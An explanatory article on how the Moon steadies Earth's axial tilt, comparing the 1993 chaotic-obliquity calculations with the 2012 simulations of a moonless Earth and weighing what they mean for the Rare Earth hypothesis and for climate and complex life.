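# The axial tilt of a moonless Earth and the Rare Earth hypothesis

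## The Moon, Earth's axial tilt and the Rare Earth hypothesis

Earth's axis is tilted about 23.4° from the perpendicular to the plane of its orbit. This angle, called the obliquity or axial tilt, gives the planet its seasons. Over the past million years it has stayed within a range of less than three degrees, mainly because of the Moon's gravity.

The Rare Earth hypothesis relies heavily on that steadiness. The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee proposed it in their book *Rare Earth* (2000), arguing that microbes may be common in the universe but that complex life, such as animals, needs a combination of conditions that few planets meet. One of these conditions is a large moon, because without one a planet's tilt might swing far enough to wreck its climate. The hypothesis offers one answer to why nobody has found another civilisation, so it bears on the Great Filter,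 a name for the combined obstacles between dead matter and a civilisation visible across space. The moon condition rests on calculations from 1993, but *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth* (Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers, 2012) found much smaller swings.

### Tilt, seasons and precession

Earth's axis points in nearly the same direction in space throughout the year, so each hemisphere leans toward the Sun for half the orbit and away from it for the other half. A planet with no tilt would have no seasons. At a tilt of 85°, the axis would lie almost in the orbital plane, and nearly the whole planet would have the months-long days and nights that only the polar regions have now.

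Over thousands of years the direction of the axis does change. Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the Moon and the Sun pull on the bulge. A spinning planet responds to this pull as a leaning top responds to gravity: its axis slowly traces out a cone. This motion is precession. Laskar (1993), in *The Moon and the Origin of Life on Earth*, an article for general readers by the French astronomer Jacques Laskar, illustrates it with the pole star. Five thousand years ago the axis pointed to Alpha Draconis, and in 13,000 years it will point to Vega. One circuit takes about 25,700 years, a rate that Kane, Vervoort and Horner (2025), in *The Dependence of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass*, put at 50.47 arcseconds a year. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so a full circle contains 1,296,000 of them.)

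Precession by itself changes only the direction in which Earth's axis leans. The size of the tilt changes because the other planets pull on Earth and make its orbital plane rock. Obliquity is the angle between the axis and the perpendicular to that plane, so it changes when the plane moves. At present it varies by only about 1.3° either side of a mean of 23.3°, in a cycle of roughly 41,000 years. According to Laskar, even this small variation changes summer sunlight at 65° north by nearly 20 percent, and such changes are central to the leading theory of the ice ages.

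### How the Moon steadies the tilt

The rocking of the orbital plane is roughly a sum of several slow rotations. Laskar lists rates from 0.67 to 26.33 arcseconds a year, with the main ones at 18.85 and 17.75. When the axis precesses at nearly one of these rates, which astronomers call a spin-orbit resonance, the rocking can cause large changes in the axial tilt. Laskar compares this to pushing a child's swing, where small pushes in time with the swing build up a large motion, while pushes at random moments do very little.

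Whether a match occurs depends on the tilt itself, because an axis precesses more slowly the further it leans. Laskar and Robutel, in *The chaotic obliquity of the planets* (1993), write the condition for resonance as

α cos ε = ν

Here ε is the obliquity and ν is the absolute value of one of the planetary rates. The precession constant, α, measures how fast the pull on the planet's bulge can turn its spin axis. For Earth with its Moon, α is about 55 arcseconds a year. At today's tilt the left-hand side is about 50, nearly double the fastest of the important planetary rates, 26.33. To match that rate, the cosine would have to fall to 0.48, which requires a tilt of about 60°. The rates of 18.85 and 17.75 require tilts of about 70°, so Earth is far from matching any of the three.

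The strength of the twist depends on the pulling body's mass divided by the cube of its distance, so the small but nearby Moon supplies about two thirds of the total and the Sun one third. Without the Moon, precession at today's tilt and spin would drop to about 15.6 arcseconds a year, and α to about 17. The planetary rates of 17.75 and 18.85 arcseconds a year would then be only two or three arcseconds a year above the precession rate.

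In a first-order formula from *Obliquity Variations in Planetary Systems* (Ward, Agnor and Canup, 2002), each planetary rate ν adds a swing in the tilt proportional to ν divided by the gap between ν and the precession rate. For the rate of 18.85 arcseconds a year, the gap is 31.6 arcseconds a year with the Moon and 3.25 without it, so the ratio rises from 0.6 to nearly 6. The gap also sets the length of the tilt cycle. A gap of 31.6 gives Earth's actual cycle of 41,000 years, while a gap of 3.25 gives one of almost 400,000 years, so the planets push the tilt in one direction for about ten times as long. The formula becomes unreliable as the swings grow, so it can't be used to predict how far a moonless Earth would tip, but it does show why losing the Moon would be serious.

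The Moon also reduces the stability it provides, because its tides slow Earth's rotation. A slower spin leaves a smaller equatorial bulge, which slows precession. David Waltham of Royal Holloway, London, made this point in a 2011 letter to *Physics Today* and concluded that the best conditions for a steady axis are a rapid spin and no moon.

### The calculations of 1982 and 1993

Waltham drew on work by William Ward, then at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (not the Peter Ward of *Rare Earth*). In 1982 Ward used a simplified model to estimate that the tilt of an Earth with its present spin but no Moon would vary by about 10° either way. He also doubted that the present spin was the right one to assume. An Earth that had never had a moon would have kept spinning faster, and its larger equatorial bulge might have made up for the missing lunar pull, keeping the tilt about as steady as it is now.

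Earth's bulge grows with the square of the spin rate, while the planet's resistance to being turned grows only in proportion to the spin, so α is proportional to the spin. To raise α from 17 back to about 50, Earth would have to rotate three times as fast, with an eight-hour day. In *Stabilization of the Earth's obliquity by the Moon* (1993), Laskar, Joutel and Robutel concluded that Ward's argument needs an original day shorter than eight hours. In the companion paper, Laskar and Robutel examined a wide range of spins and found that for days of 12 to 48 hours, which they considered more plausible, most starting tilts lead to very large and irregular variations.

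Laskar and colleagues used frequency-map analysis, which was new to the problem. For each starting tilt from 0° to 170°, in steps of a tenth of a degree, they computed the motion of the axis over 18 million years, using Laskar's earlier orbital solution for the planets. They then plotted the average precession rate from each run against the starting tilt. The curve is smooth where the motion is regular, because neighbouring starting tilts give similar rates. A break-up in the curve indicates chaotic motion, in which tiny differences at the start lead to quite different outcomes. The method needs relatively little computation, because runs of 18 million years can reveal which tilts are open to wandering over much longer periods.

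With the Moon present, the curve was smooth for tilts from 0° to 60° and irregular from 60° to 90°, the range where the planetary rates satisfy the resonance condition. If Earth's tilt somehow reached 60°, it could increase to 90° within a few million years. Beyond 90°, where a planet's rotation is retrograde (opposite in direction to its orbit), the motion was regular again.

Without the Moon, the chaotic zone stretched from nearly 0° to about 85°. A single resonance would produce large but orderly swings, but chaos appears when two resonances are close enough that the axis can pass from the influence of one to that of the other. Li and Batygin (2014), in *On the Spin-Axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth*, later traced the part of the zone below 45° to the overlap of the 18.85 and 17.75 rates, and the part between 65° and 85° to the overlap of two slower ones. They found the stretch in between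 to be weakly chaotic.

The figure of 85° describes the extent of the zone. The tilts that Laskar and colleagues saw in their moonless runs were lower, and depended on the spin they assumed:

| Spin of the moonless Earth | Length of day | Tilt in the 1993 runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 hours | Between 15° and 32° | 1 million years |
| 1.22 times today's | About 20 hours | Can exceed 50°, even from a small starting tilt | A few million years |
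| 1.6 times today's | About 15 hours | Varies by about 10° from a start at 0°, and by more than 30° from a start at 4° | A few million years |

The two faster spins represent earlier periods. Geological evidence suggests that a day lasted about 20 hours 2.5 billion years ago, and the 15-hour day is an extrapolation to the time of Earth's formation. A modest increase in spin makes matters worse because it allows the resonance condition to be met exactly. At today's spin, a moonless Earth's α of 17 is just below both main planetary rates. Multiplying it by 1.22 for the faster spin gives nearly 21, which satisfies the condition at tilts of roughly 25° and 31°, in the middle of the range where a planet like Earth might start.

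Laskar and colleagues were more guarded in their further claim that the tilt could drift all the way to 80° or 85°. Their frequency map showed nothing that would stop the axis from wandering that far, but they allowed that the drift "may be slow", and no run in the paper followed it for longer than 18 million years. Laskar was less careful in his popular article. He writes in one place that the tilt covers nearly the whole zone within a few million years, and in another that it did not do so over 18 million years. He also gives the swing at today's spin as about 15° either way, almost twice what the range of 15° to 32° implies for what appears to be the same calculation. Readers of the article could easily mistake 85° for a simulated result.

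Laskar and colleagues added that the Moon will not stabilize Earth's tilt forever. As the Moon recedes, Earth's precession slows, and the planetary resonances move down toward its present tilt. Ward predicted in 1982 that crossing these resonances could raise the tilt to 60°. Néron de Surgy and Laskar, in *On the long term evolution of the spin of the Earth* (1997), thought "the reality is much more severe" because the first important resonance lies at the edge of the large chaotic zone.

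### From the tilt to Rare Earth

Laskar drew the conclusion about life elsewhere seven years before *Rare Earth*. He argued that if a stable climate depends on a massive moon, and such moons form only through unlikely events, then astronomers should lower their estimate of how many planets have climates like Earth's by "several orders of magnitude". He thought the estimated chance of success for NASA's search for alien radio signals, which had begun the previous October, should fall by as much. He granted that other circumstances might also stabilize a climate but expected them to be uncommon. Although the astronomy in the argument came from calculation, the damage to the climate was an informed guess because, as he noted, nobody had yet simulated the climate of an Earth tipped to 85°.

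Ward and Brownlee took up the argument in their tenth chapter, *The Moon, Jupiter, and Life on Earth*, which cites the 1993 paper. They wrote that the Moon keeps the tilt nearly constant for hundreds of millions of years, and that without a large moon the axis "might vary as much as 90 degrees". The passage appears in *How did the Moon form and why is it crucial to life?* on the physics reference site HyperPhysics. Ninety degrees is slightly above the top of the 1993 chaotic zone, and Ward and Brownlee don't say how long the change would take, so they omit the caution about slow drift. Lissauer and colleagues later wrote that the range of 0° to 85° had left an impression among astrobiologists that a big moon is necessary.

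Ward and Brownlee also described the Moon as damping any tendency of the axis to change. This is misleading, because the Moon steadies the tilt by speeding up the axis's precession, and whether faster precession helps depends on the rates at which the other planets disturb the orbit. Mars, their main comparison, has a tilt and a day much like Earth's but no large moon, and Laskar and Robutel found that its tilt can wander between 0° and about 60°. But Ward, Agnor and Canup calculated that a moon with an effect like that of Earth's would have pushed Mars deeper into a resonance instead of steadying it.

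The argument that large moons are rare rests on how the Moon formed. According to the leading account, a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth, and the debris gathered into the Moon. In a passage quoted in Nave's *The Moon's Role in the Habitability of the Earth*, Ward and Brownlee stressed that the impactor had to be the right size and hit the right point on Earth at the right stage of the planet's growth. If such collisions are rare, few planets have a large moon.

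They expressed the whole hypothesis as an equation, a reply to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a string of factors. Theirs gives N, the number of planets in the Milky Way with complex life:

N = N* × n_e × f_g × f_p × f_pm × f_i × f_c × f_l × f_m × f_j × f_me

N* is the number of stars in the galaxy, and n_e is the average number of planets in a star's habitable zone, where water can stay liquid. The remaining factors are fractions: stars in a favourable part of the galaxy (f_g), stars with planets (f_p), rocky planets (f_pm), planets where life begins (f_i) and where it becomes complex (f_c), the share of a planet's lifetime during which complex life is present (f_l), planets with a large moon (f_m), systems with giant planets like Jupiter (f_j), and planets that suffer few mass extinctions (f_me). Ward and Brownlee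 did not calculate N because several of the fractions are conjectural.

Because the factors multiply, one small value is enough to make N small. If one habitable planet in a hundred has a large moon, f_m reduces N a hundredfold. This reduction is justified only if complex life needs a large moon. Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), which draws on interviews with both men, lists a tilt that keeps the seasons mild and a moon that helps to stabilise the tilt as separate conditions. In the tilt argument, the moon matters only because it helps to maintain such a tilt. If a planet's tilt can stay moderate without a moon, or if animals can live with one that does not stay moderate, f_m should be set to 1.

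This argument concerns animals rather than microbes. Ward and Brownlee thought f_i, the fraction of habitable planets where microbial life arises, was unlikely to be small. They thought complex life, represented by f_c, was the harder step, partly because bacteria were the only life on Earth for about 80 percent of the time since life began. Brownlee told *Astronomy* that any life found elsewhere is "likely to be microbial", and that animals survive in a much narrower range of environments than bacteria. A moonless planet with an unstable axial tilt could therefore have abundant microbial life but no animals, in which case their equation would not count it.

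## What the 2012 simulations found and why the tilt changes slowly

The 18-million-year runs of 1993 were long enough to find the range of tilts a moonless Earth could reach, but too short to measure how long the axis would take to cross that range. Lissauer and colleagues ran simulations of up to 4 billion years, more than 200 times as long. They found that the tilt typically stays within a band 20° to 25° wide for hundreds of millions of years.

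### How the simulations worked

Chambers had earlier written mercury, a program that calculates planets' orbits. For the 2012 study, he and his colleagues used a modified version that also tracks the spin axis of one planet. Barnes, Quarles and colleagues (2016) reused the method for Venus and describe it in *Obliquity Variability of a Potentially Habitable Early Venus*. The modified program calculates the orbits of all eight planets and the twist that the Sun and the other planets exert on the tracked planet's equatorial bulge. Laskar and colleagues had instead used an existing solution for the orbits and calculated only the motion of the axis.

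The simulated planet had the combined mass of Earth and the Moon, so that the other planets would affect its orbit almost exactly as they affect Earth's. The team nicknamed it "Earthmoo" (Kreyche 2022, *Planetary obliquity evolution*, a dissertation from Barnes's research group). Lissauer and colleagues varied its starting tilt, the length of its day and the direction in which its axis initially leaned. That direction determines whether the other planets' first pushes work with the motion of the axis or against it. The team also recalculated the size of the bulge for each length of day.

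To save computing time, the 2012 simulations used "ghost planets", copies of the moonless Earth that have different spins but share one set of orbits. The program therefore calculates the orbits only once. The copies have no mass, so they don't disturb the planets or one another.

Li and Batygin say the simulations run from 2 billion years in the past to 2 billion years in the future. The model leaves out tides, so its equations work equally well forward and backward in time. A backward run is therefore a second sample of how a moonless Earth might behave, not a reconstruction of Earth's real history.

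Lissauer's team first tried the program on Mars and got results similar to those of other researchers, but the results for Earth surprised them. Lissauer told the journalist Keith Cooper, for *Earth's Moon May Not Be Critical to Life*, that the variations were "nowhere near as extreme" as earlier calculations had suggested.

### How far the tilt moved

The typical band for a moonless Earth is about ten times as wide as the real Earth's 2.4° range. Even over 100,000 years, the moonless planet's tilt varied significantly more than Earth's does.

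Lissauer and colleagues also found that, in their simulations of the Solar System "in which planetary orbits behave in a typical manner", the tilt never covered more than 65 percent of the range allowed by the 1993 map. That range is about 85° wide, so the tilt varied by at most about 55° in them.

The 65 percent limit applies only to typical orbits because the planets' orbits are themselves chaotic. Two simulations that begin with almost identical orbits diverge over millions of years, and over billions of years a simulated Solar System can end up with orbits unlike today's. Earth's orbital plane would then rock differently, which would change the resonances that move the axis. Even in ordinary simulations, Lissauer and colleagues found that slightly different starting orbits could lead to different tilt histories. Their results therefore describe how a moonless Earth usually behaves, but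 can't be used to predict its tilt at a particular date.

Planets with retrograde rotation had steadier tilts. When the obliquity is above 90°, its cosine is negative, so the axis precesses in the opposite direction and can't match the main planetary rates. Barnes and colleagues later repeated the calculation with a much finer set of starting tilts and found that the tilts of retrograde moonless Earths hardly varied over 100 million years. Kreyche, Barnes and colleagues (2020) found an exception for planets on elongated orbits in *Retrograde-rotating exoplanets experience obliquity excitations in an eccentricity-enabled resonance*.

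If newly formed planets spin in random directions, half of those without moons should be retrograde, and Lissauer and colleagues expected these to have tilts about as stable as Earth's. The assumption is uncertain. Lissauer told Cooper that some models of planet formation produce mostly prograde rocky planets, while others produce similar numbers of prograde and retrograde ones. In a 2011 radio interview, Science Friday's *Is A Moon Necessary For A Planet To Support Life?*, Barnes estimated that about 80 percent of planets would have a stable enough climate, compared with 8 percent if a large moon were necessary. Since 80 percent is more than the retrograde half, his estimate also depends on his view that many prograde planets could cope with the swings in their tilt.

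The tilt also varied over a much smaller range on planets with days shorter than 12 hours (Cooper gives the threshold as 10 hours). The resonance condition from the previous section may explain why. Halving the day doubles α from about 17 to about 34 arcseconds a year. At Earth's present tilt, the axis would then precess at about 31 arcseconds a year, faster than any of the important planetary rates. It would match the rate of 26.33 only at a tilt of about 39°, and the rate of 18.85 only at about 56°. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023) also notes that a moonless Earth spinning twice as fast would avoid the instability. The result fits Laskar and Robutel's finding of large, irregular variations for days of 12 to 48 hours.

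### Checking the figures in the press

News reports gave different numbers for the same study. Anderson (2011), in *Life on alien planets may not require a large moon after all*, wrote that the tilt varied between about 10° and 50° over 4 billion years, and stayed between 17° and 32° for periods of up to 500 million years. Both figures are compatible with Lissauer and colleagues' summary. The first spans 40°, or 47 percent of the range on the 1993 map, which is below their 65 percent limit. The second spans 15°, somewhat less than their typical 20° to 25°, so it probably describes the calmer periods. Seed Daily's *The Odds for Life on a Moonless Earth* gives a similar figure from Barnes and his collaborators, a variation of 10° to 20° over half a billion years.

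Other reports made the swings sound smaller than they were. *Moonless Earth Could Potentially Still Support Life, Study Finds* gives the variation in tilt as "only about 10 degrees". Barnes said "10 degrees back and forth" on Science Friday, compared with about one degree for the real Earth. Ten degrees in each direction is a 20° band, which matches the published result.

The figure of 10° either way also depends on the planet's starting tilt. In the finer calculation by Barnes and colleagues, which assumed a 24-hour day, it held over 100 million years for starting tilts from 0° to 55°. Above 55°, they found separate chaotic regions extending up to 85°. A moonless planet that formed with a tilt of 70° would start in one of these regions, so the 10° figure would not apply to it.

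### Why the results do not contradict the 1993 map

The frequency map shows which tilts a moonless Earth could eventually reach, while the 2012 simulations show how far the tilt moves in a given time. If the axis drifts slowly, the tilt can cover only a small part of the reachable range in that time. Press reports that contrasted 85° with 10° were comparing the highest reachable tilt on the map with the size of a typical swing.

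The two studies agree well where they calculated the same thing. For a moonless Earth with today's spin, Laskar and colleagues found that the tilt ranged from 15° to 32° over a million years. Anderson reported almost the same range, 17° to 32°, for the calmer periods in the newer simulations.

Anderson wrote that the 1993 study did not account for how fast the tilt changes. This is a little unfair, since Laskar and colleagues had warned that the drift to high tilts might be slow.

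Cooper instead attributed the gap between the two studies to "pure computing power" and more accurate modelling. The test on Mars counts against this, because the new program and the older methods gave similar results there. *GRIT* (2021) provides a more direct test. It introduces a simulation package that treats planets as solid rotating bodies, and uses a moonless Earth as one of its test cases. The simulation included all eight planets and advanced in steps of a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. In 1993, Laskar and Robutel averaged the forces over whole orbits, which allowed them to take steps of about 200 years. The detailed simulation agreed well with the averaged theory for all three starting tilts tested.

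The older equations were therefore accurate enough. Faster computers helped mainly by making it possible to follow the axis for billions of years.

### Two fast zones and a slow bridge

Li and Batygin set out to explain why the axis drifts so slowly. The tilt changes quickly in the two strongly chaotic zones, below 45° and from 65° to 85°. In the weakly chaotic range between these zones, which Li and Batygin call a bridge, it changes very little from one million years to the next.

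They treated the drift as a random walk, like the path of someone who takes each step in a random direction. Many of the steps cancel out, so the time needed to cover a distance grows with the square of that distance. Li and Batygin measured distance by the change in χ, the cosine of the obliquity, because precession depends on the cosine. The time t needed to cross a zone is then roughly

t ≈ (δχ)² / D

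where δχ is the difference in cosine between the two edges of the zone, and D is the diffusion rate, the average squared change in χ per year.

The diffusion rate, D, depends on how far the axis moves in each step and how often it moves. In a fast zone, a step is about half the width of a resonance. In Li and Batygin's model, the two planetary rates behind the lower zone go in and out of phase about every 1.3 million years. During each cycle, χ changes by about 0.12 in an unpredictable direction. Squaring 0.12 and dividing by 1.3 million years gives a D of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

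The cosine falls from 1 at a tilt of 0° to 0.71 at 45°, so δχ is 0.29. Its square, 0.086, divided by D gives a crossing time of 7.5 million years. This is equivalent to about six steps. The same calculation gives very different times for the three parts of the chaotic zone:

| Range of tilts | Change in cosine (δχ) | Diffusion rate D, per year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | 0.29 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 million years |
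| 45° to 65° | 0.28 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 2 billion years |
| 65° to 85° | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | About 10 million years |

Measured by the cosine, the bridge is about as wide as the lower zone. It takes so much longer to cross because the diffusion rate is more than 200 times lower. (With the rounded figures in the table the answer is 1.6 billion years, which Li and Batygin give as about 2 billion.)

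The axis crosses the bridge slowly because none of the main resonances reaches into it. The bridge has only secondary resonances, which occur when the axis precesses at the average of two planetary rates, one from the pair that produces the lower zone and one from the slower pair that produces the upper zone. In Li and Batygin's model, this happens at tilts of about 51° to 56°. A secondary resonance is much weaker than a main one because it depends on two small disturbances acting together. Each step changes χ by only about 0.016 and takes more than 5 million years, and the axis needs about 300 such steps to cross.

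Li and Batygin also calculated how quickly two nearly identical starting positions diverge, the usual measure of chaos. The difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 every million years in the fast zones and every 2 million years in the bridge. The motion in the bridge is almost as hard to predict as the motion elsewhere, although the tilt drifts much more slowly there. Even an accurate map of chaotic tilts can therefore mislead readers about how violently a planet's climate would change.

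To check these estimates, Li and Batygin calculated the axis's motion numerically from starting tilts of 10°, 30°, 50°, 70° and 90°. The axis took a few million years to cross either fast zone and about a billion years or more to cross the bridge. They concluded that the 2012 results were consistent with the 1993 map, because the simulated planets had stayed in the lower zone.

If the tilt can cross the whole lower zone in 7.5 million years, it should cover about 45° in much less than 100 million years, yet Lissauer and colleagues typically found a band only half as wide. Much of this difference probably comes from the assumed spin. Li and Batygin set α at 0.0001 radians a year, or 20.6 arcseconds, which corresponds to a day of about 20 hours. The 1993 runs showed that the resonances affect the axis more strongly at that spin than with a 24-hour day.

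### How long the protection lasts

The slow bridge delays a move to high tilts but doesn't prevent it. Li and Batygin warned that their estimate of 2 billion years is rough, and that the actual time depends on the starting conditions. Because the estimate is close to the length of the 2012 simulations, they thought it "probable" that the tilt would reach the upper zone in longer runs. A planet as old as Earth, 4.5 billion years, would have had time to cross. After crossing, its tilt could swing between 65° and 85° within about 10 million years, and might take billions of years to return.

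The crossing could also be faster than Li and Batygin estimated. Their model treats the rocking of Earth's orbital plane as perfectly regular, although the orbits of the inner planets become unpredictable over about 5 million years. They argued that they could ignore this because the axis drifts faster on its own. Their argument is convincing for the two fast zones, but the drift in the bridge is so slow that irregularities in the orbits might add noticeably to it.

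Lissauer and colleagues therefore concluded only that a large moon does not seem necessary to stabilize the tilt "on timescales relevant to the development of advanced life". Hundreds of millions of years is about as long as animals have existed on Earth, so the claim is well supported if only that period matters. It is weaker if a planet must keep a moderate tilt throughout the roughly 4 billion years that life on Earth took to produce humans. Solar tides would also slow the planet's spin over that time. Kreyche found larger shifts in the tilt when he included these tides, which he set to 100 times their normal strength to shorten the calculation.

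## Whether complex life needs a large moon

The 2012 simulations by Lissauer and colleagues calculated the planet's tilt but did not model its ice, oceans or air. Li and Batygin based their view that a moonless Earth could stay habitable on how slowly its axis drifts. Whether animals could live with a tilt that wanders through 20° to 25° depends on how such a swing changes the planet's sunlight and how its ice and atmosphere respond.

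### How tilt spreads sunlight

Tilt has no effect on the total sunlight a planet receives, only on where it falls. *A First Principles Approach to the 100,000-year Problem* (2026), a study of the ice ages, gives a formula for the yearly average at any latitude. For a nearly circular orbit, the value at the poles reduces to

Q = (S / π) sin ε

where ε is the obliquity and S is the strength of sunlight at the planet's distance from its star. The average over the whole planet is S/4. A band 20° wide, centred on Earth's present tilt, runs from about 13° to 33°. The formula gives these yearly averages, as a percentage of the planet-wide average:

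| Tilt | Poles | Equator |
|---|---|---|
| 13° | 29 | 126 |
| 23.4° (today) | 51 | 122 |
| 33° | 69 | 117 |
| 55° | 104 | 102 |
| 85° | 127 | 82 |

Earth's real variation in tilt changes yearly sunlight at the poles by up to 10 percent. On the moonless planet, the poles would receive 2.4 times as much sunlight at the top of the tilt band as at the bottom, both over the year and at midsummer, while yearly sunlight at the equator would change by only about 7 percent. According to *Tidal obliquity evolution of potentially habitable planets* (2011), cool summers do more than cold winters to build continental ice sheets. A moonless Earth would therefore probably have larger ice sheets when its tilt was low and much less polar ice when it was high.

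Without the Moon, Earth's tilt would still change slowly. In the first-order formula for tilt swings, losing the Moon makes the swing about ten times larger and the cycle about ten times longer, so the tilt would move at roughly its present speed but keep going in one direction for much longer. Animals on Earth have lived through tilt changes at this pace, but not changes this large. In *Moonless Earth Could Potentially Still Support Life, Study Finds*, Jason Barnes accepted that a change of 10° would affect life but thought it would not rule out intelligent life, a judgement the simulations could not test.

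### Climates at a fixed tilt

Laskar and colleagues suggested in 1993 that a planet with no tilt might freeze over completely, because its unlit poles would let the ice caps grow without limit. Climate models did not support this. A review in *Exo-Milankovitch Cycles II* (Deitrick, Rory Barnes and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the climate can stay warm and stable at any tilt at Earth's present level of sunlight. Williams and Kasting made one of the first such tests in 1997. According to *Exo-Milankovitch Cycles I* (2017), they found that Earth could remain habitable at tilts from 23.5° to 90°, although at 90° large regions near the poles would stay frozen for long periods.

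These results concern the planet as a whole. Away from the equator, a high tilt brings very hot summers and cold, dark winters. Above about 55°, the poles receive more sunlight over the year than the equator, and some models produce a belt of ice around the equator. In the three-dimensional models of *Habitability in 4-D* (2024), moderate tilts gave the smallest temperature differences across the globe, and the highest tilts gave the hottest poles. Only high-tilt planets reached 100 °C anywhere, and they did so in at most 1.7 percent of the model's readings across places and times.

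The climate effects of a high tilt depend on the planet. Wu, Portegies Zwart and Dijkstra (2025), in *A Systematic North-South asymmetry in the Steady-state Climate*, found that ocean-covered planets with high tilts can settle into a climate with one hemisphere warmer than the other, and that faster rotation increases the difference. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* calls tilt's overall effect on habitability "uncertain and disputed", citing one argument that hot summers would speed up water loss and another that high tilts widen the habitable zone. The models provide little evidence that a high tilt would make a planet uninhabitable. They are less informative about animals, which would have to survive the seasons as well as the average yearly conditions.

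### When the tilt keeps changing

Armstrong, Barnes and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Extreme Obliquity Variations on the Habitability of Exoplanets*, found that a changing tilt can make a planet more habitable, though in principle it could harm a planet that would tolerate any steady tilt. They modeled 17 hypothetical planetary systems, most with orbits tilted 10° to 30° relative to one another. Each contained a moonless planet of Earth's mass, with a 24-hour day and a starting tilt of 23.5°, at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star. In some systems, the other planets drove its tilt between 10° and 60° in less than 16,000 years.

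The team fed these motions into a simple climate model that divided the planet into 90 bands of latitude. They looked for the cold edge of the habitable zone, the greatest distance from its star at which the planet avoided freezing over. To isolate the effect of variations in the tilt and the shape of the orbit, they repeated each calculation with both fixed at their average values. The variations moved the cold edge outward by up to 20 percent and never moved it inward. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this to the melting of ice. Ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and produces more ice, but a quickly changing tilt warms each region in turn and can melt the ice before it spreads.

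A large moon that held the tilt steady would remove this protection. For this reason, Rory Barnes argued to Cooper in *Earth's Moon May Not Be Critical to Life* that a planet near the cold edge is better off without a large moon.

Four years later, he and Armstrong co-wrote a study with Deitrick and others that ran the same 17 systems through a better climate model and mostly reversed the result. Wherever changes in tilt and orbit had any effect, they made the planet freeze more easily than a fixed tilt and orbit would have. The new model included oceans, slowly melting ice sheets and the flow of heat between latitudes. The 2014 model had no such flow, so growing ice in one latitude band could not chill the next, and the runaway freezing it was meant to test could not properly occur. That model also held temperatures artificially steady, because the heat the planet lost to space changed too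 much with temperature, by 4.95 watts per square metre for each degree, compared with about 2.09 for Earth.

Deitrick and colleagues found that the danger came from tilt and orbit acting together. In their model, once the tilt reached about 35°, a large ice cap had no stable edge. It either melted away or spread to the equator, depending on how much sunlight the whole planet was receiving. That total varies with the orbit's eccentricity e, a measure of how elongated the orbit is, in proportion to

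1 / √(1 − e²)

If a planet's orbital eccentricity falls from 0.3 to zero, the total sunlight it receives drops by nearly 5 percent. That is a large drop in this model, where a planet with Earth's tilt freezes at 97.5 percent of Earth's sunlight. But Earth's eccentricity stays below about 0.05, which changes the total by only about 0.1 percent. A moonless Earth might reach a tilt of 35°, but it would not undergo the drop in sunlight that triggered freezing in these simulations.

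One of the 17 systems was a moonless Earth with only Jupiter and Saturn as neighbouring planets. Its tilt changed slowly and relatively little, and in the 2018 model the changes did not move the cold edge. This is the closest either study came to the planet in the 2012 simulations, but it is a weak test because it left out five planets and covered only about a million years. Rock weathering and volcanoes regulate carbon dioxide over roughly half a million years. That is too slow to stop the ice in Deitrick and colleagues' systems, which could spread over a whole planet in a few thousand years, but a moonless Earth's tilt cycle of almost 400,000 years might be long enough for this regulation to soften the changes.

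The benefit found in 2014 and most of the harm found in 2018 therefore do not carry over directly to a moonless Earth. Deitrick and colleagues also thought their results were probably too pessimistic, because photosynthetic life survived Earth's global glaciations. That survival is less reassuring about animals, which the Rare Earth hypothesis is about.

### A moon's protection can fail

Even if a steady tilt helps complex life, a large moon is an unreliable way to get one. Waltham (2011) argued in *The myth of Earth's stable axis* that the Moon also makes Earth's tilt less stable over time by slowing the planet's spin. According to Cooper, Earth turned once every four or five hours just after the Moon formed. With a five-hour day, a moonless Earth would have a precession constant α of about 80 arcseconds a year, well above the 55 that Earth has today with the Moon. A moonless planet that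 kept spinning that fast would be safe from the main resonances.

The objection is sound, but the instability that Waltham describes lies billions of years ahead, and the Moon has already held the axis steady for billions of years. The objection does undermine the idea that a moon like Earth's is the best kind. According to Elser, Moore and colleagues (2011), *How common are Earth-Moon planetary systems?*, moons of about the Moon's mass are the most likely to lose their stabilizing effect during a star's lifetime, because heavier moons soon stop receding and lighter ones recede very slowly.

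A moonless planet's rotation also slows, because its star raises tides too. In his 2022 dissertation, Kreyche simulated twelve copies of a moonless Earth, all with today's spin and tilt but with axes leaning in different directions. As the planets slowed, their tilts generally climbed toward 70°. One tilt jumped from about 20° to 60° after the planet's day lengthened to roughly 50 hours, while another varied more gradually between 30° and 60°. The tilts of retrograde planets usually changed by only a few degrees over millions of years.

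Kreyche made the tides in these runs 100 times too strong, so about 45 million simulated years contain as much tidal slowing as Earth's whole age of 4.5 billion years. Some of his fastest-spinning planets, with days of about 8.5 hours, kept their tilts within about 5° for the first 100 million years, which corresponds to some 10 billion years of real slowing. A moonless planet that starts with a fast spin and a low tilt might therefore keep a steady tilt for as long as a Sun-like star shines. For slower planets, the runs could understate how much the tilt varies, because a real planet would spend 100 times longer in each chaotic region.

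Retrograde spin doesn't always keep a planet's tilt steady either. Kreyche and colleagues showed in 2020 that an elongated orbit adds a small wobble to the orbital plane, opposite in direction to the plane's usual turning. A retrograde planet's axis can turn at the same rate as this wobble. In simulations of an Earth with Jupiter as its only neighbour, this match made the tilt swing by 10° to 30° over 100 million years. Earth's orbit is too nearly circular for this to matter much, but some planets around other stars have far more elongated orbits.

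Other planetary systems also have different resonances, so the same moon can help one planet and harm another. Jason Barnes gave the example of a Jupiter closer to the Sun, which would make Earth's orbital plane turn faster. The Moon's boost to precession could then bring Earth's axis into resonance. *Obliquity Evolution of Circumstellar Planets in Sun-like Stellar Binaries* (2019) describes a similar case in a double-star system, where a moon like Earth's leaves the poles with extremely little sunlight for periods of nearly 100,000 years, separated by Earth-like periods of about 10,000 years. For planets close to their stars, *The Coupled Tidal Evolution of the Moons and Spins of Warm Exoplanets* (2025) finds that a moon can increase the planet's tilt as the moon's orbit shifts.

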